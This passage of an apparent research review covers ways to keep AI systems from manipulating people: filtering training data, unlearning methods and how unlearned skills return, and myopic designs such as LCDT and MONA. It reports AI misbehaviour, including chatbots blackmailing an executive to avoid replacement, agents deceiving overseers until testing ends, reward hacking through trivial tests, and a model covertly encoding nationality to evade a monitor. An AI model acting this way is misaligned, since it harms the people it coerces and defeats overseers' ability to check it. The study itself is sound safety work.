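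Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the plans an AI might propose are good, and that the experts approve all of those and 5% of the bad ones. About 69% of approved plans are then good. If the AI learns to exploit the experts' blind spots, so that half of the bad plans pass, only about 18% of approved plans are good. Leaving out human models does not remove the problem completely, because developers who keep rebuilding a system until its plans pass inspection are also selecting for plans that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, however.

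They also argue that a system with a programming error is more dangerous if it understands people, because a good psychological model of its users would make it much easier for the system to hide its activity or manipulate them.

In 2020, Evan Hubinger described a more specific version called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect the network to make sure it was not modelling anything else. Such a model might be much less able to trick people but could still be very valuable, for example in designing medicines. It would keep the causal reasoning that a general filter would destroy, such as predicting how a bridge bends, because that reasoning doesn't require knowledge of what people believe.

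Both proposals lose some of the most important uses of AI. STEM AI could not help researchers make other AI systems safe for people, since its own safety depends on not reasoning about people. It could even make matters worse by speeding up technology without improving anyone's ability to control it. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that it is also hard to specify a useful task without referring to what people want. Even an apparently technical problem like designing a transit system depends on facts about human behaviour, such as where people want to go.

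Avoiding human models also makes some supervision harder. Human ratings teach an AI about the people who give them, so its developers would have to rely more on automatic checks, such as whether a proof is valid or a simulated bridge stands up. Many useful tasks can't be checked this way.

Technical material can also contain information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles reveal something about the people who designed them. Scientific papers reveal more, since researchers use them to explain why they chose a method and to persuade reviewers that it was sound. A developer could reduce this information by using formal proofs and simulations instead of papers. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. But that AI would have read nothing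 written by people, so it couldn't do most of what users ask of a language model.

### Banning research on human weaknesses

A much smaller exclusion might keep more of a model's usefulness. *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, an essay by the law professor Martin Skladany in the magazine Noema, calls for laws to keep behavioural economics and neuroscience out of AI training data. The ban would cover research on loss aversion (people's tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain), anchoring (the influence of the first number someone sees on their later judgments), and how rewards and time pressure affect decisions.

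Skladany argues that checking a dataset before training is easier than anticipating every harmful thing a chatbot might write. Manipulation can be especially hard to spot in a chatbot's answers, because each message may look harmless. Governments could enforce the ban by requiring documentation, inspecting random samples of training data, and paying hackers who get a model to reveal banned material.

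This is closer to what filtering has achieved for biology. Both fields have their own literature and a recognisable vocabulary, so a filter could probably keep a model from learning many of the experimental results. It is less clear that this would prevent much manipulation. A model that had never read about loss aversion would still have read thousands of advertisements warning that an offer ends tonight, and it could learn that such warnings work without knowing the research that explains why.

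Skladany opens with a test by Anthropic in which chatbots learned from a company's emails that an executive was having an affair and that someone planned to replace them. The chatbots often tried to blackmail the executive. A chatbot doesn't need neuroscience in its training data to learn that people will pay to keep an affair secret, because that is the plot of many crime stories.

Filtering a later stage of training has not reliably removed this behaviour either. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) investigated why a version of Google's Gemini attempted blackmail in the same scenario. It traced much of the behaviour to the model that had written Gemini's training examples. For certain small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed the blackmail, but deleting those prompts from the training data did not. The researchers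 still do not know which features of the remaining data pass on the behaviour. The study filtered examples of how a model should respond, not the huge body of text used earlier in training, but it shows that deleting the obvious source of a behaviour may not remove it.

Skladany accepts that an AI might work out people's weaknesses from how they communicate, but argues that this is no reason to do nothing now. That is reasonable if the ban does little harm, but the same research also helps people resist manipulation. A shopper who asks why a website displays a crossed-out higher price needs an assistant that understands anchoring. Skladany would allow exceptions for medicine, public health and education, with the educational tools kept separate from other AI programs, but ordinary consumer advice would need an exception too.

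### An assistant that has to understand its user

General assistants are the hardest case for any proposal to leave people out of the training data. A user who asks for a less harsh version of an email relies on the assistant to predict how the reader will feel. An assistant that helps a teacher has to guess what a student has misunderstood. Even suggesting "something easy for dinner" requires some idea of what a tired person finds easy.

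Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on stories, conversations and videos reliably brings out this ability in existing models, provided that the questions have no easy shortcuts. Those models had presumably already read a lot about people, so a model trained without such text might learn more slowly. But if a developer left that text out of the first stage of training, later teaching the model to be a good assistant would still give it much of the missing ability.

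A model with a weak theory of mind might still be able to persuade people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) argues that models can be persuasive without planning around what their listener believes. A model could do this by using phrases that tend to work on most people.

An assistant also sees how its user reacts to each message. If it can reason about causes in general, it can treat these reactions as the results of small experiments, like the agent that discovered a link missing from all its training data. A developer who wants to keep a model ignorant of people therefore also has to control what it encounters after training. This is feasible for a program that designs proteins but not for one that talks to people.

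## Can it be removed from a trained model?

Researchers have made trained models much worse at mathematics or coding while leaving most of their other abilities intact, but the lost ability usually returns after a little more training. Nobody appears to have tried to remove causal reasoning this way, so the evidence comes from other skills, some of them closely related to it.

### How unlearning works

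In unlearning, the developer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it processes an input) so that it does badly on the forget set, the examples of what it should lose, but as well as before on the retain set. Most methods, according to Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, try to minimise

forgetting loss + γ × retaining loss

where a larger γ gives more weight to keeping the model's other abilities.

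Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) in 2024, and much of the later work builds on it. RMU acts in four steps on the activations at one intermediate layer.

1. Pick a random list of numbers, as long as the layer's list of activations, and multiply it by a constant. This is the target.
2. Run the model on text from the forget set. The forgetting loss is the squared distance between its activations and the target.
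3. Run the model and an unchanged copy of the original on text from the retain set. The retaining loss is the squared distance between their activations.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the weighted sum of the two losses, and repeat.

Suppose the layer had only two activations. A forget-set sentence produces (2, 5) and the target is (6, 8), so the forgetting loss is 4² + 3² = 25. One adjustment would move the sentence's activations to (5, 7), which cuts that loss to 2, but it would also shift a retain-set sentence's activations by one unit, for a retaining loss of 1. If γ is 1, the total falls from 25 to 3, so the adjustment helps. If γ is 30, the total rises to 32, so a different adjustment is needed.

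After enough of these steps, the later layers receive noise instead of information about, say, dangerous viruses. This can work only if forget-set and retain-set sentences produce clearly different activations, because otherwise no adjustment can scramble one and preserve the other.

RMU was released with WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. RMU lowers models' accuracy on these questions and tends to preserve general ability better than other unlearning methods. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found this in a comparison with one other method, LLMU. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues prefer RMU to NPO (negative preference optimisation), which trains a model to treat the forget set as examples of what not to write.

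But RMU seems to hide knowledge more than remove it. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, brief training on ordinary web text brought scores on the biology questions back to about their original level, and simple changes to the prompt also got around the unlearning. The paper concludes that the model still had the information but had learned to filter its answers.

### Losing a fact and losing a skill

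Even for a single fact, it is hard to say what a model has to unlearn. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the unlearning method NPO on a model until it no longer answered a biology question in English, but it still revealed the answer when asked in Spanish. They argue that developers should unlearn everything that expresses the same knowledge, including rephrasings and translations.

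A skill applies to problems that nobody has written yet, so the forget set can only be a sample, and the developer has to hope that the loss extends to the rest. For example, a model that loses the answer to 7 × 8 hasn't lost multiplication. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) also points out that it is difficult to remove one skill and keep another that depends heavily on it. Causal reasoning has both problems, since it applies to almost every subject and skills such as debugging depend on it.

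### Deleting mathematics or coding

In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for parameters that a model needs for mathematics and for little else. They scored each parameter by multiplying its size by the strength of the activations it acts on, once for 500 mathematics problems and once for 500 other texts. They then set the highest-scoring parameters for mathematics to zero, except those that also scored highly for the other texts.

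In the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, this meant deleting only 1.5% to 1.8% of the parameters. The model lost nearly all its ability to solve school mathematics problems, while its reading comprehension and general knowledge declined about as much as when the researchers deleted the same number of parameters at random. When they also deleted the shared parameters, the model's other abilities collapsed too. They found similar patterns in four other models with up to 8 billion parameters.

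The loss extended to three other sets of mathematics problems, while scores on five tests of other abilities mostly held steady. One of those five tests covers physical common sense, which involves everyday causes and effects, so a model can apparently lose mathematics and keep some causal knowledge. But it isn't clear exactly what the model lost, because in the sample answers that Christ and colleagues present, the edited model responded to a mathematics problem with incoherent text rather than a sensible attempt containing a mistake. The deleted parameters were also spread fairly evenly through the network, so there was no separate mathematics module to remove.

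*Dissecting Language Models* (2024) used a similar method to remove coding ability, by deleting neurons that matter much more for code than for other text. It suggests that the method could also remove harmful skills such as manipulation. Li, Sun and Weng tested the method on mathematics and coding, which are harder to separate. They could remove mathematics and keep coding, but when they tried the reverse, the model produced nonsense after losing just 0.01% of its neurons. They suspect that the two skills share neurons.

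*Reveal and Release* (2025) separated the two skills with a different method. It had a model answer programming problems, used those answers as the forget set, and used mathematics problems as the retain set. The model's pass rate on a demanding test of Python programming fell to zero, but it could still solve mathematics problems. One method's failure to separate two skills therefore doesn't show that they are inseparable.

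Li, Sun and Weng's own best method reduced performance on the target skill by more than 80%, and on other skills by less than 10%, in most of their tests. But it blocks answers and leaves the skill in the model. It checks whether a question produces activations in a region typical of the forget set, and if so, replaces the answer with "Your query is not valid." This does little to stop a system from using the skill for its own ends. The method also depends on recognising the questions. Mathematics and coding questions produced activations in separate regions of Llama 3, but causal questions might not have a region of their own, since they arise in medicine, plumbing and politics.

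### Removing multiplication, and getting it back

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested even more closely related skills. They trained a small model on arithmetic, then tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. One method, which trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the answers it should forget, left it with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU did worse on both, with 62% and 6.8%.

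The lost skill came back quickly when the researchers trained the models on it again. To find out whether better unlearning would prevent this, they trained a second model that never saw multiplication or division. They then trained the original model to copy the second's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. The original still relearned multiplication much faster than the second model learned it.

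It is hard to certify that an ability is gone, because a model that never had a skill can give practically the same answers as one that has most of it stored in its parameters. To tell them apart, testers would have to retrain both and compare how fast they learn the skill.

Lee and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They trained a new network with random parameters to imitate the unlearned model, a process called distillation. The new network picked up the skills that the unlearned model still displayed but not the hidden one. In some cases, it relearned the missing skill almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. A version that needs less computation starts from a copy of the unlearned model with its parameters partly scrambled. At its strongest setting, it matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation.

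These results come from small models. On Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, the version that needs less compute slowed the return of hazardous knowledge but lowered general-knowledge scores by 4.88% on average. The researchers suspect that they used too little training data and that a company with more resources would do better.

Without such a remedy, unlearned material usually returns. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) gave unlearned models and their originals the same further training, then tested them on facts that the unlearning was supposed to have removed. The unlearned models reached more than 88% of the originals' accuracy. Even when more aggressive unlearning cut a model's accuracy to 25% on knowledge it was meant to keep, its accuracy on the supposedly removed facts was still high after further training.

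*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that forgotten content also tends to return after training on harmless data that contains none of it. A developer could therefore restore an unlearned ability by accident in a routine update.

### A small edit with wide effects

Theory of mind is more relevant to the danger than arithmetic is. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the parameters it depends on. A typical test question describes a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and asks what Sam, who has only read the label, thinks is inside.

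The researchers found the parameters that most affected answers to such questions, excluded those that mattered most for language in general, and replaced the rest of this group with an average value. Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters did substantial damage. In Llama 3 8B, the average score fell from 61.7% to 49.0%, whereas random changes had no such effect.

Wu and colleagues had tried to spare general language ability, but most models also became worse at a broad test of knowledge and understanding, and at repeating a passage accurately. They trace this to the mechanism that most of these models use to track word order. In Jamba, which lacks that mechanism, they found no set of parameters with the same effect. The parameters therefore seem to help a model follow a text, which it has to do before it can work out what anyone in the text believes.

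The detailed scores support this reading. The test includes control questions about characters whose beliefs are true, such as someone who has looked inside the bag. The table shows average scores on the two kinds of question separately for two versions of the same model.

| Model | False beliefs, before | False beliefs, after | True beliefs, before | True beliefs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57% | 26% | 63% | 57% |
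| Llama 3 8B, trained to follow instructions | 78% | 80% | 55% | 42% |

In the first version, the edit mainly hurt answers about false beliefs, as expected if it had damaged theory of mind. In the second, those answers improved slightly, and the overall score fell only because the model did worse on the controls.

The study is weak evidence that theory of mind can't be separated from language understanding, because Wu and colleagues were looking for sensitive parameters, not trying to remove the skill cleanly, and they report the most damaging edit they tried on each model. But the study shows that a model may do worse on theory-of-mind questions for reasons that have little to do with theory of mind, and the same could happen with causal questions.

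### LOCUS: find the capability, then edit only that

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) describes a newer, more careful method called LOCUS, which has three stages.

The first stage locates the capability. The researchers pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They then copy one component's activations from the harmless question into the hazardous one. If this makes the model less likely to answer correctly, the model needed that component. They also copy activations the other way to test whether the component carries enough information to push the model towards the hazardous answer.

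In the second stage, the researchers work out what form the capability takes. For each pair of questions, they subtract one list of activations from the other. Most of these differences lie along a few directions, which together make up a subspace, like a flat sheet of paper in a room. They estimate a second subspace for ordinary tasks and remove from the first whatever overlaps with it.

In the last stage, they edit the parameters so the chosen components respond less along the remaining directions. They then train the model further to forget, changing only a small set of parameters and avoiding changes that would affect ordinary tasks.

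| Model | Hazardous questions, before | Hazardous questions, after | General ability retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 38.9% | 95.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.7% | 39.9% | 95.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 56.7% | 40.7% | 95.5% |

A cruder method trains the whole model to make forget-set answers less likely. It produced about as much forgetting in Qwen3-8B, but the model kept only 87.4% of its general ability. LOCUS is therefore more selective, but the forgetting is incomplete. Guessing would score about 25%, so Qwen3-8B kept more than a third of its advantage over guessing.

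The capability was also only partly localized. In Qwen3-8B, the most important fifth of the components accounted for about 58% of the measured effect, and the rest was spread widely. The overlap between the hazardous and ordinary subspaces was 0.19 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The knowledge came back in every model after further training on the hazardous subjects, whichever method had removed it. It generally came back more slowly after LOCUS, and Das and Roy describe recovery as "delayed rather than prevented".

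The LOCUS experiments covered only the biology, cybersecurity and chemistry questions in WMDP. These largely test specialist knowledge, so the results don't show that a skill used in every subject would have such a compact subspace. Researchers could make the same measurements for causal reasoning. If it overlapped with ordinary tasks much more than the WMDP subjects did, that would be an early warning that removing it would make the model less useful.

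### When removing facts damages reasoning

In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, it has proved difficult to remove facts without making the model reason worse. This suggests that reasoning is not cleanly separate from knowledge. When Wang and colleagues applied the unlearning method RMU to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the model stopped giving correct final answers to many hazardous questions, but its scores on three difficult tests of mathematics and science also fell sharply. Another unlearning method, NPO, reduced all three scores to zero.

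Some of the hazardous knowledge also remained. In a smaller reasoning model, 19.7% of the written reasoning still contained relevant information after RMU, such as grounds for ruling out a wrong option. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found the same dilemma in models that also process images, where existing methods either left substantial leaks in the reasoning or severely damaged it.

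The damage may have occurred because recalling facts and reasoning about them use some of the same mechanisms, or because the methods did too little to protect reasoning. At least some of it was avoidable, since Wang and colleagues' own method preserves reasoning much better and also reduces the leaks. Their method adds examples of worked reasoning to the material that the model must retain.

That remedy would be hard to use for a developer who wants to remove causal reasoning, because worked solutions to problems in science or programming are full of steps like "if we change this, that will happen". Including these solutions in the retain set would help preserve causal reasoning, but leaving them out could damage reasoning in general.

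Liao and colleagues instead train the model to work out whether a question falls within the forbidden subject and, if so, to decline with a coherent explanation. This preserves general ability better than earlier methods. But to decline causal questions, a model would need enough understanding of causes to recognise them, including those that don't look causal.

### The missing experiment

A literature search found no attempt to unlearn causal or counterfactual reasoning as such. In *CiPO* (2026), the "counterfactual" in "counterfactual unlearning" refers to the plausible wrong answers that replace the forgotten ones. Lizzo and Heck (2026) come closer in *Unlearning in LLMs*. They ask whether models might be more efficient and robust if they dropped some of their internal representations and used outside tools instead. They mention counterfactual reasoning and complex causal inference as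 tasks where specialised tools tend to do better, but they neither test the idea nor propose it as a safety measure.

A first experiment could use small networks like those Miller and colleagues trained to answer counterfactual questions about pairs of numbers. In the earlier example, y = 2x + u and one pair was x = 3, y = 7, so the disturbance u was 1. When the question is what y would have been if x had been 5, a network that can reason counterfactually keeps the disturbance of 1 and outputs 11. If the disturbances average zero, a network that can only make ordinary predictions outputs 10.

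The forget set would contain counterfactual questions, and the retain set would contain ordinary predictions from the same data. If unlearning removed only the counterfactual step, the network's answers should change from 11 to 10 rather than become random. The researchers could also train a twin network that never saw a counterfactual question, as Lee and colleagues did with multiplication, and compare how fast the two networks learn the skill.

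Small networks do no useful work, so removing causal reasoning from them can't show how the removal would affect a model's usefulness. To test that, researchers would need an open-weight language model that already answers new causal questions well. They could generate thousands of problems on many subjects from random structural causal models, and write closely matched questions for the two sets. The clinic where doctors mostly treat severe cases is an example of such a problem.

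| Question | Correct answer | Set |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the treated patients recovered? | 58% | Retain |
| Severity came before treatment. What share would recover if the doctors treated everyone? | 70% | Forget |
| Doctors treated at random, and treatment affected severity. What share would recover if they treated everyone? | 58% | Forget |
| Half of a shop's apples cost 90p each and half cost 50p. What is the average price? | 70p | Retain |

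The question about apples requires the same sum as the first forget-set question, 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50. If the model gets both wrong after unlearning, it has lost some arithmetic ability, and its wrong answer to the clinic question is weak evidence about its causal reasoning. The rest of the retain set would cover general knowledge, translation, chemistry, and causal facts the model can simply recall, such as that smoking causes cancer.

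The researchers should leave debugging, designing experiments and checking plans for side effects out of both the retain set and the forget set. Training the model to retain these skills might indirectly preserve causal reasoning, and training it to forget them would keep the researchers from finding out whether the skills depend on causal reasoning. They should instead measure the skills before and after unlearning.

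**Ruling out shortcuts.** The test questions should use subjects and wordings that did not appear in the forget set, because a model might lose only the ability to answer questions in a familiar style. Researchers should also check that a simple program can't answer them from surface features, as a random forest could with CLadder. The score should combine results on the two kinds of question, so that a model that refuses everything doesn't count as a success. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents such scores, which balance factual and counterfactual accuracy.

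Knowing which part of the reasoning failed would also help. *Better Think Thrice* distinguishes between recognising that a question changes the conditions and reasoning correctly under the new ones. A model that only stopped noticing the change would confidently give the wrong answer, 58%, to the second question in the table, which is arguably more dangerous than the original ability. Researchers should therefore train the model to say that it can't tell.

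Unlearning anything does some general damage to a model. For comparison, the researchers should use the same method to remove an unrelated skill of similar difficulty from another copy of the model, as Christ and colleagues did when they compared their deletions with random ones. Only if removing causal reasoning did more damage than removing the unrelated skill would the result suggest a special link between causal reasoning and other abilities.

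**Testing for recovery.** The researchers should measure how much of the ability returns when a prompt explains the method, after further training on unrelated text, and after further training on a few causal problems. They should test the ability on subjects that this training did not cover, and read the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. They should also repeat the tests on a distilled copy, since distillation has so far worked best at making the removal last.

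The results could fall into several patterns.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Causal reasoning disappears on new subjects and returns slowly, and other abilities match the comparison model's | Causal reasoning is separable |
| Causal scores fall only on familiar wordings | The model lost a style of question |
| Causal scores fall everywhere but recover after brief training | The ability is hidden, not removed |
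| Debugging and planning get worse too, but translation and chemistry do not | Developers can remove it, but at the cost of work that needs it |
| Everything gets worse together under several different methods | Causal reasoning is entangled with general competence |

A model might also fail the causal questions but fix unfamiliar bugs as well as before. This would be a sign that the removal was incomplete, even though it looks like the ideal outcome. By choosing changes that work, the model would still be correctly answering interventional questions about code, as we would expect from the theorems about capable agents. A developer who wants the model to keep its debugging ability therefore can't remove all interventional reasoning and has to choose a narrower target.

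The most useful version of the experiment would remove only causal reasoning about people. The forget set might include a story in which a compliment makes Ana trust a seller, and that trust makes her buy. The retain set would include a story with the same structure about a pump, in which heat opens a valve and the open valve lowers the pressure. If the model could no longer reason about Ana but could still reason about the pump, testers should then describe Ana as a machine with parts that respond to inputs. If the model could still predict her behaviour from that description, it would have lost very little, because it could translate the problem that way itself.

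Judging by experiments on other skills, a first attempt would probably lower causal scores without much harm to translation or general knowledge, but the ability would probably return after brief training unless the researchers distilled the model. A failure to separate causal reasoning from other skills would be hard to interpret, since coding and mathematics also seemed inseparable until someone used a different method. A clear success that survived the recovery tests would be more informative, because it would show that separation is possible in at least one model.

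## Can a system know causes and effects but be kept from acting on them?

A system can have an accurate world model and still ignore some of its predictions when choosing what to do. Designs that work this way avoid the main difficulties of filtering and unlearning, because the developer doesn't have to keep knowledge out of the system or worry that removed knowledge will return. They can remove a system's reason to deceive people in particular situations, and one of them has worked in small experiments with language models. But a system that ignores its effects on people also loses useful kinds of influence, and no existing design rules out deception entirely.

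### An agent that treats other people's choices as fixed

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) proposes the most drastic design. An ordinary causal planner compares actions by predicting what each would cause. An LCDT ("lonely causal decision theory") agent does the same, but first edits its causal graph. On every path from its action to another agent's decision or a later decision of its own, it cuts the arrow leading into that decision and replaces the influence with a fixed expectation about what will be decided. As a result, it plans as though its action won't change what anyone, including its future self, decides.

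The agent makes these cuts only when it chooses what to do. It can still learn from experience how people respond to it, and its world model can stay accurate.

In the bluffing game described earlier, a weak defender stands its ground to keep the attacker away. An LCDT defender would treat the chance of an attack as unaffected by its choice. It would then gain an extra point by retreating and nothing by standing firm, so it would retreat honestly. Sahbane and colleagues' defender also became honest when they cut the link between its choice and the attacker's response during training.

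Shimi and Hubinger test their idea on a game of repeated imitation. In each round, a person picks one of two actions, and the agent scores by picking the same one. The agent knows what the person will pick in every round except the last, which is worth far more. If the agent got every earlier round wrong, the person copies its choice in the last round. Otherwise, the person picks at random.

Suppose there are ten rounds, with 1 point for each of the first nine and 100 for the last. An agent that matches the person nine times has an even chance in the last round, so its expected score is 9 + 50 = 59 points. An agent that fails nine times on purpose gets 100. An ordinary causal planner would therefore fail on purpose to control the person's final choice. An LCDT agent treats that choice as beyond its influence, so it calculates that failing on purpose would only lose points, and it matches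 the person in all of the first nine rounds.

Another of their problems concerns an agent that can't tell whether it is in a test or in real use. Misbehaving earns it 4 points in real use, but in a test it earns only 1 point and then has to stop. An ordinary planner has a reason to behave well until the tests are probably over. An LCDT agent assumes that its behaviour can't affect what the overseers do, so it sees no advantage in waiting and misbehaves at once. Hubinger considers this the main benefit of LCDT, because developers would see the bad behaviour during training and could correct it.

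The drawback is that an LCDT agent has no reason to ask a person to open a door. Opening the door is the person's decision, so the edited graph has no arrow leading to it from the request, and asking looks no better than staying silent. Even if the agent has learned that people nearly always open doors when asked, it ignores this when choosing. In a comment on the post, the researcher Koen Holtman points out a similar problem when a person decides the agent's reward, because the agent then has no reason to prefer any action over another. It may do well if the reward comes from a sensor.

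### Objections to LCDT

LCDT depends on the agent's world model labelling people as agents. If the model instead represents a person as a collection of cells and signals, none of which is an agent, LCDT has no links to cut and the agent can deceive freely. One commenter imagines such an agent concluding that it can't influence people, but that certain inputs to a "biological neural net" produce useful results. Shimi and Hubinger hope that models will learn the concept of an agent naturally, or that developers could teach them to apply it as broadly as people do. Holtman thinks even imperfect labels would suppress some manipulation.

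Another objection is that the edited graph can be incoherent. Joe Collman, an alignment researcher, describes an LCDT agent considering whether to burn a kite while someone is flying it. The agent must treat the person's behaviour as fixed, so it might be 99% sure that the kite will be gone and 80% sure that the person will still be flying it. Holtman replies that the agent could still calculate a score for every action, perhaps by predicting that the person will mime flying a kite, but agrees that decisions based on such predictions could be strange or dangerous. Hubinger accepts the incoherence because it occurs only when the agent chooses an action and does not interfere with learning.

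Collman's more serious worry is that an LCDT agent would accept enormous side effects for a tiny gain elsewhere, because it ignores any harm it causes by influencing people's decisions. Hubinger replies that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, not one that behaves well, and that developers would notice and correct harmful behaviour in training. They could do so only for harms that come up in training and that they can recognise.

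Some behaviour close to deception also remains possible. In another of Collman's examples, the agent secretly swaps the wiring of two buttons, so that a person who presses one gets the effect of the other. The swap does not change which button the person chooses, so cutting the link to that choice does not prevent it. Shimi replies that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring, and Collman notes that it would have no reason to reveal it either. Holtman suggests that if a goalkeeper remembers that a robot footballer usually shoots left, the robot might exploit this by shooting right. Shimi doubts that this counts as deception.

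Shimi and Hubinger answer the door problem by using LCDT agents as simulators. In their main example, the agent has to output whatever an imaginary advisory group would answer. The group consists of a person who can pass parts of a question to copies of themselves, who can pass on smaller parts in turn. The agent can produce the group's answer without influencing anyone, so LCDT takes away nothing it needs. An ordinary planner might tamper with its model of the group to make the answers easier to predict, but an LCDT agent has no reason to.

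The simulated group would still have to be honest, because an accurate simulation of dishonest people would reproduce their lies. Collman also argues that any detailed simulation of people will contain parts that count as agents. The LCDT agent would assume that it couldn't influence those parts, and so would misjudge how to adjust its own simulation. Hubinger called this "a real concern" and hoped that the agent could simulate people by some other means. The proposal describes how an agent should decide, but doesn't give a method for training a neural network to decide that way.

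### Cutting a different link

Other designs keep more of an agent's useful influence by ignoring a narrower set of effects. Holtman observes that LCDT breaks the last link in any causal chain leading to a person's decision, whereas a counterfactual oracle breaks the first.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe this oracle as a question-answering system that chooses its answers as if nobody would ever read them. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides an answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. The reward is

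I × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity to predict, o is the oracle's answer, S is a score such as −(F − o)², and I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if it is not. Since only hidden answers can earn anything, the best answer is the average value that F would have if nobody read the prediction. An answer that manipulates its reader gains nothing.

This matters when a prediction influences what it predicts. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, a small network predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company was going to make 6 and the network predicted 6, the company made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network's error therefore fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. If its reward had depended on published predictions, the best answer would have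 been 10.5, which would have been correct only because publishing it raised the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

The oracle can answer only questions whose answers a machine can check without anyone reading them. For example, its answer about whether a treatment works will be useful only if people try the treatment even when the answer is hidden.

Holtman's own approach, counterfactual planning (2021), is more general. The agent builds a planning world that deliberately differs from the real one, finds the best action there, and carries it out in the real world. LCDT fits this description, but Holtman's main examples change only the software that the agent expects its own computer to run. Suppose people can correct the agent's goal by typing into a terminal. If the agent plans as though its computer will pursue the present goal whatever they type, it has nothing to gain by influencing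 them. It is easier to imagine a computer running different software than a person flying a kite that no longer exists, and Holtman considers this approach more coherent than LCDT.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), the designer marks certain parts of the world as "delicate", such as a user's mood or opinions. The agent learns to maximise only the effects of its actions that do not pass through those parts. For example, a recommender might have to choose between a cooking video that a user will watch for 6 minutes and an infuriating one that the user will watch for 5. The infuriating video also puts the user in a mood to watch 4 more minutes of similar material. An ordinary recommender counts 9 minutes against 6 and picks the infuriating video. If the user's mood is marked as delicate, the recommender leaves out those 4 minutes and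 picks the cooking video.

| Design | Effects it ignores when choosing | What it has no reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| LCDT | Those that pass through anyone else's decision, or its own later ones | Ask for help |
| Counterfactual oracle | Those that follow from someone reading its answer | Take account of how its advice will change things |
| Counterfactual planning, with a terminal | Changes that people make to its goal | Keep the terminal working |
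| Path-specific objectives | Those that pass through parts marked as delicate | Cheer up a user on purpose |

These designs all change what an agent gains by influencing people, but the influence can still occur by accident. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) distinguishes influence that raises an agent's score from influence that may be only a side effect. If the user were going to watch the infuriating video for 7 minutes, the path-specific recommender would choose it for the watch time and still make the user angrier.

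### Approving each step without waiting for the result

MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) trains an agent to ignore any later rewards its actions might lead to, and relies on an overseer for foresight. It does not require anyone to list the delicate parts of the world. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (*MONA*, 2025) designed the method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a high reward in a way the designers would not want.

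In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it, even much later. MONA instead trains each action to maximise

reward for this step + approval for this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, made without seeing its results. An agent can therefore learn long plans, but only ones made of steps the overseer considers useful. It may know of a trick that would increase its reward ten steps later, but training gives it no credit for setting up the trick.

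Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to control its approval for the current step, which it could do by misleading the overseer about that step. A chatbot trained this way could still learn to flatter, because a compliment can win approval in a single step. The theorem on myopic agents doesn't rule this out either.

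The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, and it earned reward when the program passed those tests. A second model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its programs earned high rewards but did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

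In the second task, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model learned to covertly convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but said that an otherwise identical English teacher had "very little disposable income". It made more correct decisions than is possible without using nationality, and hardly ever triggered the monitor. When the researchers switched the nationalities on the applications, its performance dropped sharply. The same switch made no difference to the model trained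 with MONA, which did about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

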